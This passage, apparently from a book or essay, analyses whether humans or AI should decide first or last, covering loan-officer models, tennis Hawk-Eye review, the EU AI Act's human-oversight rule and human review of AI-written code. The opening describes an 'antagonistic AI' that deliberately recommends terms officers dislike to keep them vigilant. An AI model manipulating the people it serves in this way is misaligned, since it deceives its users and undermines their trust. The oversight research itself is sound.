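They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which keeps officers working by recommending terms they dislike. The earlier table includes a case where the officer is in charge and the AI succeeds half the time. If half of that AI's successful recommendations were instead for terms worth 80% of B to the bank and nothing to the officer, the officer's success rate would rise from 60% to 70% and the bank's profit from 74.0 to 76.5.

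A bank would presumably try paying officers for effort before it made its own software worse, but the model omits pay by design. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that organisations have to reward oversight explicitly, and that motivating vigilance costs more as AI errors become rarer. Suppose checking a file takes effort that an officer values at $5, and always reveals an error if there is one. A bonus of $50 per error found makes checking worthwhile if the AI is wrong in one file in ten, but the bonus has to be $5,000 if the AI is wrong in one file in 1,000. The bank pays about $5 a file either way, but gets a hundredth as many corrections in the second case. Planting files with known errors would let the bank reward vigilance more often, but would give the officers more work.

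### Employees who choose whether to check

Employees often decide for themselves whether the AI acts first. A lawyer can draft a contract personally, or have an AI draft it and then check the result carefully or hardly at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes this choice rationally and an institution that sees only the outcome.

If the worker is right with probability p_w, the AI is right with probability p_a, and the worker detects a share φ of the AI's errors, delegated work comes out right with probability

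p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

The last factor is there because a worker who detects an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong. Detecting more errors takes more effort, and each extra unit of effort reveals fewer errors than the one before. The worker compares the value of a better result with the effort of checking and redoing the task.

In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. The institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort against its own payoff. The table applies their formulas to workers who need 2 units of effort to do the task and differ only in how good they are at finding the AI's errors.

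| Worker's choice | AI errors detected | Results right | Payoff to worker | Payoff to institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task alone | – | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates, poor checker | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, fair checker | 25% | 72% | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Delegates, good checker | 59% | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

All three kinds of worker gain by delegating, but the institution gains only from the good checker. The poor checker knows exactly how often the AI is wrong but doesn't check, because even a little checking would take more effort than it is worth to this worker. The poor checker still gains by delegating because the effort saved makes up for the less accurate results. The fair checker does check, but not enough to offset starting from the AI's weaker work.

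Behaviour can also change suddenly. At any level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks they delegate, so they delegate all of them or none. Suppose doing a task lowers a poor checker's payoff by 1 instead of 2. If the AI is right 67% of the time, this worker does every task alone and gets 75% right. If the AI improves to 68%, the worker delegates every task without checking and gets 68% right.

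Accuracy falls here because the AI is less accurate than the worker. Once the AI is right more than 75% of the time, even unchecked delegation improves the results, so the problem is most serious when the AI is good enough that workers are tempted to delegate to it but still less accurate than they are. Raising the worker's stake in the result can also help. The poor checker in the table would do the task alone again if success were worth more than 20 to them instead of 14.

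### When a slightly better AI makes the decision worse

A person can also ignore what they know to avoid blame, even when using it would take no effort. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, model a decision-maker who has private information and sees an AI's honest verdict before deciding. The decision-maker wants to be right, but if they are wrong, they would prefer the AI to be wrong too so that they can share the blame. They may also prefer the AI to be wrong when they are right, because they then look better than it.

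Suppose 60% of loan applicants would repay. The officer's private reading of a file is right 75% of the time, and the AI's verdict is independent of that reading. The officer gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a mistake the AI also made, but loses 3 for a mistake made against the AI's advice.

Suppose the AI is right 69.2% of the time and recommends refusing an applicant whose file looks good to the officer. Given both the file and the recommendation, the applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying. The officer's expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3 from approving the loan and 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3 from refusing it. The officer is therefore indifferent, even though approval is twice as likely to be right.

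If the AI is any better than this, the officer refuses. The officer always follows an AI with accuracy just above 69.2%, whatever the file says. With an AI just below that level, the officer uses both sources and refuses only when both point to a default. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call the boundary the *dependency threshold*.

| AI's accuracy | What the officer does | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|
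| Just below 69.2% | Refuses only if the AI and the file both suggest default | 76.2% |
| Just above 69.2% | Always follows the AI | 69.2% |

The tiny improvement in the AI lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points, and the officer would now do better with no AI. The AI has to reach 76.2% accuracy before decisions are as good as they were below the threshold.

The reverse can happen when people gain from outperforming the AI. Suppose the officer gains 3 for being right when the AI is wrong, gains 1 when both are right, and loses 1 for any mistake. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, an officer whose own accuracy is just below 75% uses both sources, and 81% of decisions are right. An officer just above 75% ignores the AI, and the accuracy of decisions falls to 75%. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this cutoff the *humility threshold*.

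Neither drop occurs if the extra credit for being right when the AI is wrong equals the extra penalty for being wrong when the AI is right, including when both are zero. A bank can therefore avoid both drops by judging officers on whether they were right, regardless of what the AI said. That may be difficult after a default, when the file still shows that the officer ignored the AI's warning.

### Tennis umpires under review

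Professional tennis is an unusually clear case of a human deciding first and an AI correcting the result. In 2006 major tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. When a player did, Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, showed where the ball had landed, and its reading overrode the umpires' call. The umpires made each call without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading, and Hawk-Eye's average error was only 3.6 mm. Researchers can therefore tell whether a call was right even if no one challenged it, which they can rarely do for loans or diagnoses.

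Hawk-Eye had also recorded matches before players could challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared the umpires' original calls in 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it.

Umpires became more willing to call close balls in. For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, the share of "in" calls rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. For balls just outside the line, the share of wrong calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. It fell for balls just inside the line.

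Umpires moved towards wrongly calling balls in, a mistake that was easier to correct under review than wrongly calling them out. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge usually gives the challenger the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can lead to an argument.

The umpires did not become noticeably careless. For all balls within 100 mm of the line, the rate of wrong calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is compatible with the idea that early layers make less effort, because Hawk-Eye was only a partial backstop. Successful challenges corrected only 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so most mistakes still affected the match. A system that silently corrected every wrong call might have reduced umpires'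 effort more.

Correction also roughly offset the extra mistakes on balls just outside the line. If challenges corrected about a third of all mistakes on these balls, about 22% of the calls ended up wrong, compared with 25% before review was introduced. Applying the same correction rate to the umpires' old mistakes would have given a prediction of about 17%.

The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and nearly all the matches without review came earlier. The change for balls just outside the line differed from the change for those just inside by 14.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the difference was 10.2 points, which could be due to chance. However, umpires also adjusted within a match. After a public reversal, they moved away from the mistake they had just made, and they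 seemed to react more strongly when it was a wrong "out" call. Almog and colleagues cite similar findings about baseball umpires under a challenge system introduced in 2026.

An earlier version of the paper used the same change in calls to estimate how much umpires minded being overruled. It assumed that they paid attention only as far as this was worth the effort, so their accuracy before review showed how much effort attention took. It also assumed that Hawk-Eye didn't make the balls any easier or harder to judge, so the change in their mistakes under review showed how much more or less they minded making one. It then used the share of mistakes that players challenged to work out how much umpires minded each public reversal.

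By this estimate, having a wrong "out" call overturned was 37% worse for an umpire than an uncorrected mistake had been before review was introduced, even though Hawk-Eye had corrected the call. A wrong "in" call was about as bad for the umpire as before.

The current version leaves this estimate out. Almog and colleagues now say their data can't separate embarrassment from concern for reputation, learning, or a wish to avoid disputes about replaying the point. That seems right, since an umpire who felt no shame might still call more balls in to keep the match moving. Lagziel and Tsodikovich cite the earlier estimate as evidence that people dislike an AI being right when they are wrong, so their model now has less support.

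### What the law requires

An organisation may have to give a person the last word even if this doesn't improve accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the current rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly;
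- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't require either the human or the AI to decide first. An officer who decides after seeing an AI's advice could meet its conditions, and so could one who supervises an AI that approves loans by itself. But an AI that corrected officers' decisions would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 if nobody could overrule it, however accurate it was.

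The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. No one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This amounts to a veto rule with two human layers after the AI. There are exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

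None of this applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III includes credit assessment, so banks have until December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

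Article 14 secures an officer's power to override the AI, but it can't make the officer use that power well. Huang and colleagues' poor checker could have every power the article lists and still check nothing. The Act also requires companies that provide AI systems to make awareness of automation bias possible. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes this focus on providers because it doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, an officer with two minutes per file may understand overreliance but not have time to avoid it.

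Experts also miss errors when reviewing is their only task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The experts had the last word, but they were more likely to let an overly harsh mark stand if they thought an AI had given it, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

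The way an organisation assigns responsibility can reduce accuracy. A bank might give officers the final decision so that a named person answers for each loan. If it investigates only the defaults in which an officer overruled the AI, it creates the incentives that lead to the dependency threshold, and officers may start to repeat the AI's verdicts. Also investigating a sample of the mistakes in which officers followed the AI would make the risk to officers more equal between the two kinds of mistake.

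### What people consider fair

People affected by a decision may also care about the order. Ling, Shao and Cai (2026), in *Who Leads the Dance?*, ran three online experiments about financial investments, consumer recommendations and promotions at work. Each participant considered a process in which either the AI or the human went first. In all three experiments, people judged the process and its results fairer, and were more satisfied, when the AI went first.

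The preference was stronger when the outcome was unfavourable and when people thought the AI was less capable. An applicant who has lost a promotion may want to know that a person had a chance to notice something the AI missed. The preference may therefore weaken as people trust AI more.

These are judgements about a procedure, and people could judge it fair even if the human second layer only confirmed the AI's decisions, as the bank in the SCHUFA case may have done. A bank that wants to be fair, and not just look fair, has to check that its officers do more than that.

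The bank can also calculate how much accuracy it loses by having a person decide last. In the earlier example where the AI's new-error rate was 0.05, 16.2% of decisions were wrong with the AI last and 16.6% with the officer last. Having the officer decide last for legal or fairness reasons would then mean 4 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications. Many banks and applicants would probably accept that, but they might not if the difference were 40 per 1,000.

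## Drafting and searching: when the first mover sets the starting point

A loan officer who disagrees with an AI's "refuse" has only one other answer to choose. But banks also need loan memos, market analyses and software, and there the second layer starts from a complete draft, which it can replace only by writing another. If an AI drafts the memo on the bakery and doesn't mention that its lease expires next spring, the officer may correct every figure and never think of the lease.

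Open-ended work is also harder to evaluate. A borrower repays or defaults, so it is fairly clear whether a change corrected an error or introduced one, but a memo can be good in parts, and competent editors may want different changes. Anchoring affects drafts as well as verdicts, but even an officer immune to it would have to work with whatever the first layer produced. The order therefore depends on whose starting point is worth building on.

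### A model of inherited steps

Sen and Jakkaraju's *When Should AI Follow?* treats such work as a series of small steps, each either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). A layer never goes back to a finished step. A layer's score is the share of its steps that are adequate, and the pair's score is the average of the two layers' scores.

Each new step depends on how the last few went:

1. The layer looks back at a fixed number of recent steps.
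2. It takes a weighted average of their 1s and 0s.
3. If the average is at least 0.5, the next step is adequate. Otherwise it is inadequate.

The "human" and the "AI" differ only in how they weight past steps. Over five steps, the human's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from oldest to newest, while the AI weights all five equally. Sen and Jakkaraju base the human rule on evidence that people give more weight to recent outcomes, and the AI rule on algorithms' consistent treatment of past data. A layer with no history tosses a coin for its first few steps.

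The two rules can choose differently after the same five steps.

| Last five steps, oldest first | Human's average | Human's next step | AI's average | AI's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 |

The difference then lasts because good and bad runs both reinforce themselves. In the top row, the AI adds a success and drops an old one, so three of its last five steps are still successes, and every later step succeeds too. The human adds a failure, which lowers the average to 0.20, and every later step fails.

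The second layer inherits the first layer's opening steps as its own history. For example, the human might take ten steps, and the AI might start from the first five and then take fifty of its own.

| Human's first five steps | AI's rule | Human's score | AI's score | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | Equal weights | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | Equal weights | 20% | 0% | 10% |
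| 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | Coin tosses | 20% | About 50% | About 35% |

The AI amplifies whatever starting point the human gives it. When that start is weak, the AI does better to ignore the human and search at random, because half of its random choices succeed.

Sen and Jakkaraju simulated many versions of this, varying the length of the tasks, the memory and the inheritance, with 1,000 runs for each. They rank three arrangements:

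1. A strong human goes first, and an AI with equal weights follows.
2. The AI goes first, and a strong human follows.
3. A weak human goes first, and an AI that searches at random follows.

The top arrangement's average score is higher than even the best score with the AI first. Sen and Jakkaraju attribute the gap to wasted search, because a human who inherits a long search gives most weight to its last few steps and makes little use of the rest. Where the AI-first order does best, the AI generates more than 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human uses. Their everyday example is two analysts, one who gives a language model a precise specification to extend and one who asks for a broad menu of analyses and picks from it.

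### How much the model assumes

A "strong" human in the winning arrangement is one whose steps went well in that run. Humans who go first all begin with coin tosses and follow the same rule, so their strength is luck. Their score also makes up half of the pair's score, so selecting strong ones raises the result before the AI does anything.

If we average over all humans instead, and every layer looks back five steps, both orders score exactly 50%, because every run is as likely as the one with its successes and failures swapped. The model therefore supports putting a human first only if we already know that this human starts well. Firms often know who their experts are, but the same reasoning would favour an AI that starts well. After the opening 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the human rule also produces only successes. The two rules disagree on only 4 of the 32 possible five-step histories.

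When the average is exactly 0.5, both layers take an adequate step. This rule favours the AI when the memory is four steps long, as in Sen and Jakkaraju's worked examples, although they say it favours neither layer. If coin tosses set the four remembered steps, the AI's next step is adequate 69% of the time and the human's 56%, because the AI's equal weights produce ties more often.

Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that the core of their main result follows directly from the AI's updating rule, and they regard this as the mechanism they set out to show. For drafting, I think the more serious problem is that no layer in their model can revisit a finished step. A second layer can continue the first layer's work but can't repair it, so its correction rate, as defined in the earlier chapters on layer quality, is zero. An officer who edits an AI's memo spends most of the time revising finished work,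 which the model doesn't allow.

The model also leaves out the time and money that searching takes. Sen and Jakkaraju note that this favours arrangements with a lot of searching, and that including realistic costs would strengthen the case against having a human filter an AI's output. That depends on whose time is expensive. If an AI can produce forty outlines of a memo for a few cents, it matters little that the officer uses only ten, unless the officer has to read all forty.

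### The test on company mergers

Sen and Jakkaraju also tested the ranking on 33,860 mergers and acquisitions. The task was to predict how far share prices moved around each announcement, beyond what normal market movements explain. They fitted statistical models to the earlier half of the deals (2008 to 2013) and tested them on the later half (2014 to 2020). The naive forecast in the table predicts the past average for every deal.

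| Arrangement | What the model could draw on | Error above the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert first | Three deal characteristics chosen from theory, and their pairwise combinations | 0.17% |
| Machine first, then a filter | All seven characteristics and their pairwise combinations | 0.19% |
| Novice | A full specification with 99 parameters, unfiltered | 0.28% |

The expert shortlisted five characteristics. Using three at a time gave ten models, and the table shows their average. Nine of the ten predicted better than the filtered machine search, and three of the comparisons were statistically significant. All ten predicted better than the novice's model, which had fitted the earlier deals best.

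The ranking matches the theory, but every arrangement did worse than the naive forecast, and only 0.02 percentage points separate the top two. The ten expert models also share characteristics, so they are not independent tests.

The experiment also involves no human and no modern AI. It uses penalised regression, a standard statistical method that shrinks or drops terms that add little, for both the "AI" and the manager who filters the machine's search.

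The expert's models had 6 candidate terms, the machine's had 28, and the novice's had 99 parameters. Models with more terms tend to fit more of the noise in old data, so the difference in size alone could produce the ranking. Three randomly chosen characteristics might have worked as well as the expert's, but the test didn't include that comparison.

### Stronger models, same final grade

Sen and Jakkaraju's best arrangement needs a person whose starting point is worth building on, which is doubtful when the AI alone does much better work than the person. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks such as evaluating vendor contracts and analysing business experiments. Each participant was randomly assigned either no AI or one of 13 language models. Experts graded the work out of 7, and participants who scored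 5 or more had their $15 payment doubled.

For analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also graded the models' own answers.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with AI, whether weak or strong | About 4.35 |
| The strongest models alone | Above 6 |

With a weak model, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. With the strongest models, the work people submitted scored at least 1.6 points lower than the AI's own answers. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the grade of a model's own answers by 0.51 points but barely changed the grade of people's work with it (−0.03 points).

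The slope of that flat line is uncertain. Given its standard error, it could be anything from a loss of about 0.33 points to a gain of about 0.27 for each tenfold increase, so people may have preserved up to half of the models' improvement. In the comments on Merali's post *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, one reader pointed out that two outlying models could account for the slope. Still, the gap between the two slopes is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

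An earlier experiment did find that people's final work improved with better models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which has the same main title but studies translation, Merali gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in model computation raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. That would be roughly 0.3 points on the later experiment's scale, just above the range consistent with its flat line. Perhaps the results differ because translators tend to ask for the whole text at once and then edit it, whereas consultants ask for help with pieces.

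Merali describes participants as degrading the AI's drafts, but they weren't given finished drafts. They had a chatbot to use as they liked, whereas the answers graded above 6 came from giving the model the whole task at once. Some participants may have written most of the work themselves and never seen an answer that good. The difference matters because an organisation should limit how much people can edit if they spoil good drafts, but should have the AI write a draft first if they never ask for one. Merali says in the post that the experiment wasn't designed to reveal the mechanism.

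Whatever the reason, people whose final work scores about 4.35 regardless of the model improve on weak AI work and fall short of strong AI work. Putting them last with full power to rewrite therefore does more harm to quality as models improve, and newer models are already stronger than those Merali tested. The exception is a person who knows something the AI doesn't, such as a loan officer who has just met the bakery's owner. Merali's participants had no such knowledge to add because their tasks were self-contained.

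*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* covers 1,482 data analysis sessions in which AI agents worked with simulated human collaborators. Adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their contributions. Real colleagues may coordinate better or worse than simulated ones.

A bank can also have an officer decide last without letting them rewrite the AI's memo. The officer could accept it or send it back with a reason, so the final step would again be a verdict. Merali's graders gave the strongest models' work high marks, so experienced people can at least sometimes recognise better work than most of their colleagues would write.

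### Human review of AI-written code

Programmers already work this way. One programmer proposes a change, called a *pull request*, and a reviewer either accepts it or asks for revisions before it becomes part of the program.

Reviewers can catch mistakes that automated tests miss. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of established software projects review 296 AI-written changes. Most of the changes had passed automated tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. Their reasons ranged from untidy code to a failure to fix the original problem. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to feedback,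 so newer systems that could would probably do better.

The same maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that had already been merged into the projects. If those merges were right, the reviewers had a new-error rate of 32%, which would be alarming in the last layer of a decision. But asking for changes is not a final refusal, and on average the maintainers considered the human-written changes 90% of the way to acceptable. They also worked without some of their usual automated checks. A reviewer of open-ended work can always find something to improve, so an organisation that counts every request for changes as a caught error will overestimate what its reviewers contribute.

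In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People took part in reviewing about 16% of the changes. Only AI agents reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 61% had no recorded review.

The gap in human oversight is much smaller within projects that contain both kinds of code, where people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. These figures may miss people who read a change and merged it without commenting. The content of the comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes gave instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes, so many reviewers were directing the author as much as judging the work.

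Human reviewers also discuss AI-written code slightly more. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an AI had written the code.

In the same data, developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% from human reviewers. The AI's suggestions may have been worse, or developers may have found them easier to ignore. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did. Over 95% of the AI's comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked what the code was for, discussed testing and explained things to each other. An AI reviewer therefore seems a poor replacement for a human one, even if it finds defects that the human would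 miss.

### When the last layer runs out of time

Human reviewers also have to keep up with the growing amount of code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the amount of code in each change submitted by a person rose by 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. If developers spend as long reviewing as before, they spend about a third as long on each line. The share of changes that Meta's reviewers reached within 24 hours fell.

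Writing code faster then does little to increase the amount of software released. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood) describes research in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more software, because people still had to do the later steps. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

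Many organisations have responded by using AI in the last layer too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure may be somewhat high. An agent that has misunderstood what a program should do is likely to approve code based on the same misunderstanding, and a second layer is least useful when it shares the first layer's errors.

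AI review doesn't seem to have relieved human reviewers either. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. This could be partly because the teams with the worst backlogs were the quickest to try it. Developers found it more useful to have proper time and support for reviewing, deal with problems before the review stage, and save reviewers' attention for what matters most. Reviewers were also shifting towards questions of design and intent.

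That advice resembles Sen and Jakkaraju's winning arrangement, though its reasons are more practical. A person who settles what a program should do before the AI writes it thinks through a page instead of reading thousands of lines, and a misunderstanding is much easier to fix at that stage. The same person can still accept or reject the result at the end, while tests and an AI reviewer check the individual lines.

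The evidence for this arrangement is thin because it comes mostly from developers' reports of what works for them. None of these studies randomly assigned people either to write the specification or to review the finished code. A bad specification also does more harm under this arrangement, because the AI may build the whole program on it. Sen and Jakkaraju's AI could escape a weak start only by choosing at random, but a language model can ask the person what they meant before it writes anything.
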